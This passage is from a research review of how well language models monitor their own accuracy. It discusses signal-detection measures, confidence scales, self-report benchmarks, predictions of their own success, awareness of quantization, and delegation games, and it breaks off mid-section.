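AUROC has a further weakness as a measure of monitoring, which is that it tends to rise with skill at the task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains why. Suppose a model must decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, that the evidence for each type follows a bell curve, and that the model answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

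d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A model that labels 84 per cent of positive sentences and 16 per cent of negative sentences as positive has a d′ of about 2.

The model can base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and be more confident the further that evidence lies from the criterion. Even if it uses this evidence perfectly, its AUROC will be only about 0.66 when d′ is 1, because many right answers rest on weak evidence. When d′ is 3, its AUROC will rise to about 0.90 because the evidence is clearer, not because the model is better at monitoring itself.

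Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect monitor would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which measures metacognitive efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means the model's confidence reflects all the evidence behind its answers, and 0.7 means some of that evidence is lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information between answering and rating its confidence.

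*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from them. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. With at least 10,000 trials for each model and task, M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90. All were reliably below 1, so each model's ratings captured only part of the available information.

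Neither GPT-5's nor DeepSeek's M-ratio differed significantly between tasks, but both models' AUROC varied with d′. Someone using AUROC alone would have concluded that these models monitored themselves better in some tasks than in others. In one comparison, Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC when sorting speech from writing than DeepSeek had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative.

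A stable M-ratio across three tasks fits the one-capacity hypothesis for confidence ratings. But Mistral's M-ratio varied between tasks by up to 0.20, and all three tasks require the same kind of judgement about single sentences. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is wholly independent of task skill and general confidence. Like AUROC, the M-ratio doesn't measure where confidence comes from, so it can't identify a model C.

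*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study, uses similar reasoning. It calculates how much skill a model with ideal metacognition would need to predict its failures as well as the real model does, then compares this with the real model's skill. Models that performed better overall, such as GPT-4, also had better metacognition. The two abilities may grow together, or the method may not fully correct for skill.

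### Four models and 224,000 answers

Most questions people ask language models aren't choices between two responses. Cacioli (2026) tried to extend signal detection theory to open questions in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a single-author preprint whose history shows how fragile such results can be. He gave 8,000 factual questions to four small open models: Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures (settings that control how random the output is), for a total of 224,000 trials. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

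In the first version, Cacioli claimed that the model most skilled at the task was the worst at monitoring its own performance. Mistral had the highest d′, 1.60, and the lowest M-ratio, 0.85, while Gemma had the lowest d′, 0.95, and an M-ratio of 1.05. Cacioli also wrote that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in completely opposite orders, but Llama-3-Instruct came third on both.

Cacioli dropped both claims in the third version, from July 2026. One reason is that an open question involves no choice between two fixed responses, so it has no d′ in the usual sense. He now treats the M-ratio as undefined for such questions and has replaced it with a measure based on information theory, which estimates how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once we know the confidence figure.

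The other reason is a grading error. The original scoring program looked for a close match between the model's answer and a list of accepted answers, which penalised the wordiest model. Marking a right answer wrong lowers the model's measured accuracy and makes its confidence in that answer look misplaced, which distorts the measure of monitoring too. A second version of the paper, which already used the new measure, had reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. With corrected grades, the rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence is −0.80 on one set of questions and 0 on the other. Even −0.80 would mean little with only four models, and Cacioli has withdrawn the claim.

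The new measure also ranks the four models in the same order as AUROC. Gemma, which tied for first on the M-ratio in the first version, now has the least informative confidence on both sets of questions.

Confidence is about twice as informative in the best of the four models as in the worst, and how informative it is also varies by subject. Accuracy falls as the temperature rises, but confidence stays about equally informative for three of the four models. If a user keeps only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rises from 47.8 to 74.0 per cent for Llama-3-Base, but only from 62.7 to 80.1 per cent for Gemma.

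The result on temperature gives some support to the idea that doing a task and monitoring it can vary separately. However, as Cacioli acknowledges, token probability also reflects how fluent an answer is, so this may not be monitoring in any interesting sense. When people checked a sample that included other models, 18.4 per cent of the answers that the corrected grading program rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4, so small differences in the rankings are unreliable.

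### The confidence scale

A further problem with stated confidence is that models repeat a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six main models for their confidence on general-knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common figures made up 78 to 92 per cent of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68 per cent of the questions and was right on 79 per cent of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85 per cent of those questions.

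The models still favoured certain numbers when the scale changed. On a scale from 3 to 38, most responses were still multiples of five, and up to 21 per cent were clearly outside the permitted range. On a scale from 60 to 100, the answers clustered even closer to the top.

Dai and Wang also report that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 works better than the usual one. The M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. All six models improved, as did a seventh added as a check. The improvement persisted at other temperatures and with other wordings in the models they tested under those conditions.

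But there are two reasons to doubt the size of this effect. First, Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from how often right and wrong answers exceed a confidence cut-off. Their d′ therefore isn't an independent measure of a two-way decision, and the ratio has much the same conceptual problem that led Cacioli to abandon it for open questions. Second, the effect of a cut-off depends on the scale. A cut-off of 0.9 admits ten figures on the 0–100 scale (91 to 100), but only 19 and 20 on the 0–20 scale and only 5 on the 0–5 scale. Raising the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.95 would change every "95" from high confidence to low, and GPT-5.2 gave that figure for 42 per cent of the questions. Some of the apparent gain in monitoring may therefore come from the choice of cut-off.

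The favourite numbers are strong evidence of a response style, and that evidence doesn't depend on any of this arithmetic. But they don't show that response style is the only influence on the models' stated confidence. AUROC on the ordinary scale ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so when the models departed from their favourite numbers, they usually did so in the right direction. A good sense of question difficulty could account for the lower end of that range, as model C shows, and might account for the upper end too if the questions varied more in difficulty.

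### Answers presented as the model's own

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. A chat model's transcript marks which parts came from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the user's part or the model's, then asked six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families how likely the answer was to be right.

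On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, confidence was higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own. The difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were in the same direction, at 8, 11 and 22 points. A wish to please the user would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model infers from having generated the answer that it must have been confident in it.

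In this experiment, however, the model often hadn't given the answer. For each question, the researchers put each of the four options in the model's part of the transcript, including options the model would never have chosen. The result therefore shows an effect of attributing the answer to the model. Actually having written the answer might add to the effect, but this test can't show whether it does. The effect also appeared in open-ended questions and mathematics problems, so the multiple-choice format doesn't explain it.

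Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration, but the models may just have become less confident in every answer. Three of every four answers in the main test were wrong by design, so a general drop in confidence would improve both the calibration error and the Brier score, even if the models were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted confidence separately for right and wrong answers, and found a cluster of wrong answers that received almost no confidence when presented as the user's but up to 60 per cent when presented as the model's. This suggests that the models did become somewhat better at telling right from wrong. Calculating an AUROC for each condition would be the natural way to settle the question.

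The models' figures were also inconsistent with one another. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence figures for all four should add up to 100 per cent. For answers in the model's part of the transcript, the total averaged between about 198 and 315 per cent, depending on how the researchers asked. For answers in the user's part, it averaged between 135 and 243 per cent. A model that accurately reported a single coherent estimate of the odds would not produce these totals, but a model might have such an estimate and convert it badly into percentages each time.

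Much of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate comparison based on the probabilities of the answer letters, the base models were fairly well calibrated. The assistant training made them more accurate but raised their calibration error by 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Training might therefore worsen calibration more by changing how models express an estimate than by removing the estimate, but calibration errors alone can't confirm that.

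### Before and after answering

If the same monitor produces a model's confidence both before and after the model answers, the later estimate should usually be more accurate, because the model has more information by then.

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem, then solved it, and then estimated the chance that its solution was right. (Kale calls the later estimate a judgement of learning, but it is an ordinary retrospective judgement.)

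| Model and task | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

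AUROC rose in five of the six cases, but only the rise for Claude in mathematics was clearly larger than the margin of error. Claude's stated confidence did not predict which mathematics problems it would get right before it tried them, but predicted this quite well afterwards. Its calibration in logic became worse, and Kale suggests that long reasoning can create false certainty.

GPT-5.4's results in logic show that calibration can improve with little change in sensitivity. Its calibration error fell by two-fifths after it had answered, but its AUROC hardly changed. It had become less overconfident without becoming noticeably better at picking out its mistakes.

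The comparison may be flawed because Kale limited the models' output to 450 tokens, or a few hundred words, and a difficult proof or puzzle may need more. If the limit cut some solutions off, a model could lower its confidence just by detecting that a solution was incomplete. This is still a kind of monitoring, but it is much easier than judging whether a finished argument is sound.

Kale also had two people classify 200 wrong answers. When a model had invented a fact or misused a theorem, its confidence averaged 84 per cent before it answered and 76 per cent afterwards, the highest for any type of error. Confidence was lowest when the reasoning had gone wrong without any invention. The change in confidence after answering did not distinguish the types of error. A single monitor could produce these differences in confidence if the model represents invented facts much as it represents real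 ones.

Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, made little difference to calibration. But on 201 new questions about local events in Marathi-speaking areas, AUROC before answering fell to 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude, and the calibration error rose to about 0.4 for both. Kale notes that these questions differed from the others in more than their local subject matter, but the result suggests that models are worst at recognising their ignorance on the topics they know least about.

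Earlier research was less encouraging about models' ability to judge their performance afterwards. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a peer-reviewed study by Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), compared people with successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini (formerly Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, tested over two years. People and models estimated how many questions they would get right, and afterwards how many they had got right. Both groups tended to begin overconfident, but only the people then adjusted their estimates towards the truth, according to *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's report for Carnegie Mellon University. In a game of identifying 20 hand-drawn sketches, Gemini on average predicted that it would get 10.03 right, got 0.93 right, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.40 right.

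This is compatible with Kale's findings because the two studies measured different judgements. Kale asked about one answer at a time, and much of the improvement was in the size of the figures or in ranking one answer above another. Cash and colleagues asked for a total, and a model can rank its answers fairly well while greatly overestimating the total. The models in Cash's study were also older. The sketches were an unusually hard test of hindsight, since a model that mistakes a drawing of a whale for a teapot will probably be just as confident in "teapot" when it looks again.

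## Describing its own abilities and condition

People can also ask a model general questions about itself, such as whether it is good at tax law, whether it would refuse a certain request, or whether anyone has altered it. Tests made up of such questions are called self-report benchmarks. The model's claims in these tests are broader than in a confidence test, where it judges a single answer and the researcher grades that answer. The researcher checks these broader claims against known facts or the model's behaviour.

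When researchers check a model's claim about itself only against facts about AI systems, the claim may be right because those facts were in the model's training data. Burnell and colleagues' point that metacognitive knowledge may be a special case of world knowledge applies most strongly to such claims. Claims about the model's own behaviour are harder to get right from training data alone, though a model can get some right from general knowledge of how language models behave.

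### Questions about being an AI

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, and later benchmarks have drawn on it. It has seven components, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) lists some of the dataset's tasks, which require a model to state facts about itself (including its limitations), recognise its own text, identify its deployment context and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge.

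*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses several of these tasks. One question is whether the model needs three meals a day to live, and another is whether it can improve its conversational abilities based on the current conversation. Because the instructions define "you" as the AI itself, these become general-knowledge questions about language models. They concern limits, but another model or a well-informed person could answer them equally well.

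In the self-recognition task, the model continues a short passage and later tries to tell its own continuation from the human original. A model that can tell machine-written text from human text would pass even without knowing its own style. In another task, the model reads a text and judges where it comes from, such as an evaluation or ordinary use. Neither task tests whether the model knows about its errors.

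### What AwarenessBench measures

AwarenessBench, published in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2026, tests 18 models on 15 "cognitive functions" using 14,381 samples. Eight of the functions concern other people or the model's surroundings, such as understanding cultural norms or planning. The other seven fall under metacognition and self-awareness. The table also includes the three tests by Ezra and colleagues.

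| Source | What the model does | Does it test knowledge of errors or limits? | Another way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | States its confidence in an answer | Yes | Give one well-chosen figure every time |
| Li and colleagues | Says whether it can solve a problem | Yes | Always say "no" when most problems are too hard |
| Li and colleagues | Lists the conditions it used to solve a puzzle | Indirectly | Work out which conditions the puzzle requires |
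| Li and colleagues | Rates its own metacognition from 1 to 5 | It only collects claims | Describe itself favourably |
| Li and colleagues | Says what an AI like itself can't do | Only limits common to AI systems | Recall facts about AI |
| Li and colleagues | Recognises its own text | No | Tell AI text from human text |
| Li and colleagues | Names its favourite things ten times | No | Always give the same stock answer |
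| Ezra and colleagues | Predicts which words it would list | No | Know common word associations |
| Ezra and colleagues | Predicts whether it would answer a request | Limits on what it will do | Know the usual rules for AI systems |
| Ezra and colleagues | Ranks questions by difficulty for itself | Partly | Know which subjects need long answers |

Only the first two tests directly compare the model's judgement with its own success, and both have weaknesses. Li and colleagues score confidence only by calibration error, which doesn't measure sensitivity.

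The test of knowledge boundaries counts a model as correct if it says it can solve a problem and does, or says it can't and fails. The problems are at expert level, and a model that solves 20 per cent of them would score 80 per cent by always saying "no", without knowing anything about a particular problem. Li and colleagues give 20.2 per cent as the chance score, but tossing a coin between "yes" and "no" would give 50 per cent whatever the model's accuracy, so beating their baseline is not evidence of self-knowledge.

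The self-rating test uses 18 statements from a questionnaire designed for people, including one about recognising and accepting one's limitations. Li and colleagues treat high ratings as evidence of better metacognition. They do not check the ratings against behaviour, so a patient who wrongly claims to know their limitations would score well.

Li and colleagues also tested 36 people on a smaller set of questions. Even the lowest-scoring of three groups beat the median model by 18.1 per cent on metacognition and 50.6 per cent on self-awareness. However, people's self-awareness score came from only two of the four tests, because the others didn't suit humans. For one of the tests they did use, recognising one's own writing, they fixed people's score at 100 per cent after a pilot test, which must account for part of the self-awareness gap.

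Models with higher overall scores tended to be worse at listing the conditions used in a puzzle and at giving stable answers about favourite things. Li and colleagues see this as uneven development. But they scored the listing task only on puzzles the model had solved, so stronger models probably had to explain harder puzzles. And a model that names a different favourite ice cream each time may not have a favourite.

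### Predicting its own behaviour

Ezra and colleagues came closer to checking models' claims about themselves against their behaviour. They asked 15 models to predict features of their own responses, then collected those responses in separate sessions.

In the association test, the models listed five words they associated with a target word, and in another session picked out which of several words would have been on their list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63 per cent of the time. Most of the words weren't on the lists, so a model that always answered "none of them" would have beaten the 50 per cent that Ezra and colleagues treat as chance. The models chose far too many words. This is a poor result, but a model could know its errors well without being able to predict which words it will produce.

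The second test used about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some dangerous. The models predicted whether they would answer each request, responded to it in a separate session, and judged in a third whether the response counted as an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted correctly only 32 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss, though replies in the wrong format counted as errors and may explain some of this. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting that they wouldn't answer a request and then answering it. A model would make this kind of mistake if it recited the rules for AI systems instead of predicting its own behaviour.

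The difficulty test comes closest to measuring a model's knowledge of its own errors. Models ranked four exam questions by how hard they would find them. Ezra and colleagues counted questions the model got wrong as harder than those it got right, and broke ties by counting the question on which it used more tokens as harder. Larger models ordered about 70 per cent of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60 per cent. Four reasoning models answered more questions correctly than four comparable models without reasoning (88.2 against 80.1 per cent on average), but were no better at ordering pairs (68.3 against 68.7 per cent).

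But a model that is right 88 per cent of the time will have one right and one wrong answer in only about a fifth of pairs (2 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.21). Token counts decide nearly all the other pairs. For strong models, then, the test mostly measures how well they predict the length of their answers, which is easier for anyone who knows that algebra takes more working than geography.

Scores on the three tests were almost uncorrelated across the models, and Ezra and colleagues conclude that each test measures a different capability. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because the study covered only 15 models and the tests' reliability is unknown. The one-capacity hypothesis also predicts little correlation here, because an internal estimate of correctness would be of little use for predicting word associations or refusals.

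Ezra and colleagues also asked models to write a multiple-choice question they would probably fail, along with the correct answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, explaining that it would have to recall precise digits. Nearly all the models could answer their own questions. The task is strange, since anyone who supplies the correct answer presumably knows it, but Ezra and colleagues point out that it has solutions, such as asking for digits of the two primes that were multiplied to make a given number. No model found such a solution or objected that the task was impossible. The models' explanations sounded like common descriptions of why language models fail and had little to do with what these models got wrong.

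### Predicting success before starting

A more useful test is to ask a model whether it will succeed at a particular task, then give it the task. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* distinguished this kind of prediction from judging a proposed answer. The researchers trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before seeing any answer. The models did this well and their ability partly generalized to other tasks, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

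Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, had models list everything they knew about a topic, rather than describe their knowledge, and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. All the models they tested showed some grasp of how much they knew, given sufficient scale. A model might do this by recalling items until none are left, which wouldn't help it say in advance how much it knows.

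In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (accepted at ICLR 2026), Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models predict their own success on whole programming tasks. They studied Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of completing each of 1,140 Python tasks, and attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate.

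Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance, as measured by AUROC, at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. More capable models weren't generally better at this, although the Claude models improved with capability. If this ability came only from general competence, it should have risen with capability in all three families. However, task difficulty alone could explain an AUROC above chance.

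The second experiment added money. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. It gained $1 for completing a task it had accepted and lost $1 for failing. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do each one. The expected profit per contract is therefore:

profit = ½ × (share of doable contracts accepted − share of impossible contracts accepted)

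A model that accepts every contract earns ½ × (1 − 1), or nothing. One that accepts 70 per cent of the doable contracts and 40 per cent of the others earns 15 cents per contract. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents.

With experience, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. But its AUROC didn't improve, and it became only somewhat less overconfident. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing. In Nelson and Narens's terms, Sonnet's control improved much more than its monitoring. It could already tell good contracts from bad ones to some extent, and it began to profit from this when it became choosier.

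Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success. This gives some support to the idea that one estimate guides both the stated chance and the decision. But each model stated a chance and made a decision for every contract, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the stated chance. Several models also declined many more contracts after failures, while their stated chances fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but failure may instead have changed the models' decisions more directly than it changed their estimates.

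In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software problems and estimated their chance of success after each step. Only four models predicted success significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step, even though they had learned more about the problem by then. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on those they went on to fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

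### Models that didn't know their own precision

The studies so far test whether a model can describe abilities it has always had. An October 2026 study tested whether models notice a change. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, worked with four open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. They quantized the models' parameters from 16 bits to 8 or 4 bits, using several methods. (A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values.)

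Researchers asked 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of language models whether they had been modified internally, whether they were quantized, and which of the three precisions they used. Each question came in 240 forms, with the order of the options varied. Even the 16-bit originals often answered wrongly, so the useful comparison is how the answers changed after quantization. They did not change meaningfully at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B answered much as before, and results varied widely between quantization methods.

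Izawa and colleagues then showed each model one of its own answers to an ordinary question before asking again, much as therapists show patients videos of their failed movements. Showing the models their answers didn't reliably help.

To test whether the models had any information about their own precision, Izawa and colleagues trained probes to identify it. A probe trained on internal activity from identical prompts was almost 100 per cent accurate immediately after the first quantized layer and stayed above 80 per cent in later layers. They also fed text from all three versions into the 16-bit model and trained a probe on the resulting activity. That probe was right just under 40 per cent of the time, when chance is 33 per cent. The text contained very little evidence of the precision, so it is unsurprising that the models failed to learn from their own text.

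The first probe was trained on labelled examples of all three versions. Rounding millions of parameters will almost inevitably change a network's activity in some consistent way, so a probe can learn which pattern belongs to which version. A model has only its own activity and nothing to compare it with, and that activity need not indicate that it results from rounding or that anything is wrong. The probe's result therefore doesn't show that the models "know" their precision but can't say it.

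Comparison also helped when Izawa and colleagues trained the models to judge text. With a single text, accuracy rose from 33 to only about 38 per cent. With texts from all three versions side by side, it rose to about 60 per cent, because the models learned to pick out the 4-bit text more than 85 per cent of the time. They still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit texts.

Finally, the researchers trained a single adapter, a small set of added parameters, to work with all three versions of a model. The prompts were identical, so only the model's internal activity could reveal the right answer. Accuracy passed 90 per cent within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100 per cent on differently worded questions. In a control test with three identical 16-bit models, accuracy stayed at chance, which is good evidence that the adapter was using internal activity.

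However, the adapter failed on other quantization methods. It labelled 8-bit models made by those methods as 16-bit, and its accuracy fell sharply even when the researchers kept the method and changed only how many parameters shared a rounding scale. Training on two methods didn't solve the problem. The trained models also became more likely to say they were modified or quantized when they weren't. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned to match particular patterns to particular labels, and had not learned to recognise quantization. (A later section deals with internal signals that predict whether an answer is right.)

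### Is this anosognosia?

The analogy with anosognosia fits a quantized model better than an ordinary one, because a quantized model has an earlier, intact state. But patients with anosognosia are unaware of the deficit itself, such as being unable to move an arm. A patient who knew about the paralysis but not which artery was blocked would not be diagnosed with it. Reduced numerical precision is more like the blocked artery, since it is a possible cause of a deficit rather than a deficit itself.

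Izawa and colleagues also measured what the models had lost. These are the changes on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions from many subjects, in percentage points:

| Model | 16-bit score | Average change at 8 bits | Average change at 4 bits | Largest loss with any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −6.4 | −11.0 | −25.5 |
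| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −15.7 | −43.3 |

Most of the 8-bit models had no deficit to detect. Apart from one version of Gemma, none changed by more than 0.6 points on this test or on a second test of reasoning. A statement from one of these models that it works as well as ever would therefore be correct, even though a statement that nobody has modified it would be false.

The 4-bit models' answers also didn't follow their losses in performance. Qwen3-8B lost the least on average, yet it was the one that more often said it was quantized. Qwen3-32B lost 43.3 points with one method, but its answers hardly changed on average. Izawa and colleagues suggest that severe performance loss explains the differences between models' answers, but this doesn't fit Qwen3-8B very well.

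They also compare their results with the double dissociations found in patients, because the trained models could state their precision but couldn't recognise that they had been modified. Both questions are about the same alteration, and neither is about a lost ability. A double dissociation would require one model to recognise a loss in mathematics but miss one in law, and another model to do the reverse.

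The badly damaged versions would make a fairer test. One quantization method lowered Gemma's scores by about 20 points on both ability tests. Researchers could ask that version and the original to predict their success on the same questions, as Barkan and colleagues did with programming tasks. If the damaged model's predictions stayed as high as the original's, they would not reflect its deficit. If they fell along with its scores, they would reflect the deficit but not its cause.

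## Deciding whether to stand by an answer or ask for help

A model can state 95 per cent confidence in every answer and lose nothing by it. Researchers therefore also give models choices that affect a score, such as whether to keep an answer, skip a question or pass it to someone else. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to be right. Suppose a right answer earns *g* points, a wrong answer costs *l* points, and skipping the question earns *s* points for certain. Answering is worthwhile when *p*, the chance of being right, is high enough:

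p × g − (1 − p) × l > s, or equivalently p > (s + l) ÷ (g + l)

If a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and skipping earns 1, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50 per cent.

A bad choice may come from poor monitoring or from poor control. The score also exists only in the prompt, so these tests rely on the model treating it as a goal, which it may not do. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models asked for help even when doing so was certain to lower their score.

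### The Delegate Game

Animals can't say how confident they are, so psychologists let them decline difficult trials and check whether they decline the ones they would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) adapted this approach for 17 models. Because language models can convincingly imitate human writing about introspection, Ackerman wanted a test in which imitation wouldn't help.

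Each model first took a baseline test with no option to delegate. In the game, the prompt began with an imaginary teammate's record on 50 other questions. The model then received new questions and could answer each one or hand it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's total score. If the teammate is right 40 per cent of the time, the model should hand over any question it has less than a 40 per cent chance of getting right. The questions covered difficult science and obscure facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

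A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore used partial correlations to measure how closely a model's decisions followed its baseline results after removing the influence of other variables, including the subject, the length of the question and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also removed the influence of the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

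Many models were still more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong than ones they had got right, but the relationship was weak, with a highest partial correlation of 0.3. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

A model may be confidently wrong, so baseline correctness is a harsh standard for judging its decisions. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spread its probability over the answer options in the baseline test. This partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models' decisions were thus more closely related to their uncertainty than to their errors, and the first result was weak partly because their uncertainty was a poor guide to their errors.

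The models also misused the information they had. Some were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate who had been right every time. In Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever achieved a higher team score than the more accurate of the two players would have achieved alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short-answer factual ones.

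A mechanical explanation is also possible. In the multiple-choice game, the model picks from a set of tokens that includes "delegate" alongside the answers. When it is unsure, no answer has a high probability, so "delegate" may be the most likely token without any separate judgement of confidence. Ackerman ran another version in which the model first produced only its decision whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained in the models tested.

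A larger gap is that the controls for difficulty cover what makes a question look hard and what people would find hard, but not which questions other language models tend to get wrong. If language models in general tend to get a question wrong, a model may delegate it because of a sense of difficulty they all share. Adding other models' results on the same questions to the analysis would test this directly.

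Choices seem to be better evidence than stated confidence. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings followed surface signs of difficulty more closely than their game decisions did, and in most cases followed entropy less closely. In a simpler game, models gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass. The results were broadly similar, but the choice to pass depended more on how hard the question would be for people.

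### The Second Chance Game

A person may know that they can answer a question but not know in advance what they will say. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman gave a model a question from the baseline test, told it that its earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one. The model couldn't see the earlier answer, so to avoid repeating it, the model had to work out what it would have answered.

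Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. To control for this, Ackerman told them their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. If a model changes 10 per cent of its answers after this neutral message and 40 per cent in the game, the increase is 30 of a possible 90 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.33. The best models reached only about half the score that perfect self-prediction would give.

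A model might also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making its choices noisier. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy. A model choosing at random, for example, would score at chance on the questions it had originally missed, and one picking implausible options would not favour its original second choice. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that fitted none of these strategies on both sets of questions.

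Even their success may have another explanation. Telling a model that an earlier answer was wrong suggests that the obvious answer is incorrect, so the model could respond by avoiding whichever answer seems most obvious. It might do the same if told that someone else had got the question wrong. Repeating the game with another model's mistakes would show whether the effect depends on the answer being the model's own.

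Ackerman found that the pattern of success across models differed between the two games, and concluded that predicting one's own answer is a separate skill from judging one's confidence, and a rarer one. This is plausible, because a model could estimate its chance of being right without predicting what its answer will be. But the models also differed in how readily they followed each game's instructions, and the comparison doesn't separate this from skill.

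When Grok 3 delegated short-answer questions, it sometimes added the answer it would have given, and this often resembled its baseline answer. Yet on the same sets of questions, it did not change its answers more often in the Second Chance Game. It could produce the relevant information in one game without using it in the other.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

In a preprint, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) compared the choices models make before and after answering. He tested 20 models on 524 items in six tasks. In the first five tasks, the model answered each item, then decided whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it was right. In the sixth, the model first chose whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline.

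The main measure for the first five tasks is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Suppose a model gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong. If it withdraws 12 of the wrong answers (60 per cent) and 8 of the right ones (10 per cent), its withdraw delta is the difference between these rates, +50 points. A model that keeps every answer scores 0, as does one that withdraws every answer. But the measure depends partly on how cautious the model is. A model that can identify its errors but withdraws only its worst answers will have a small delta.

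Cacioli sorted the models into three profiles:

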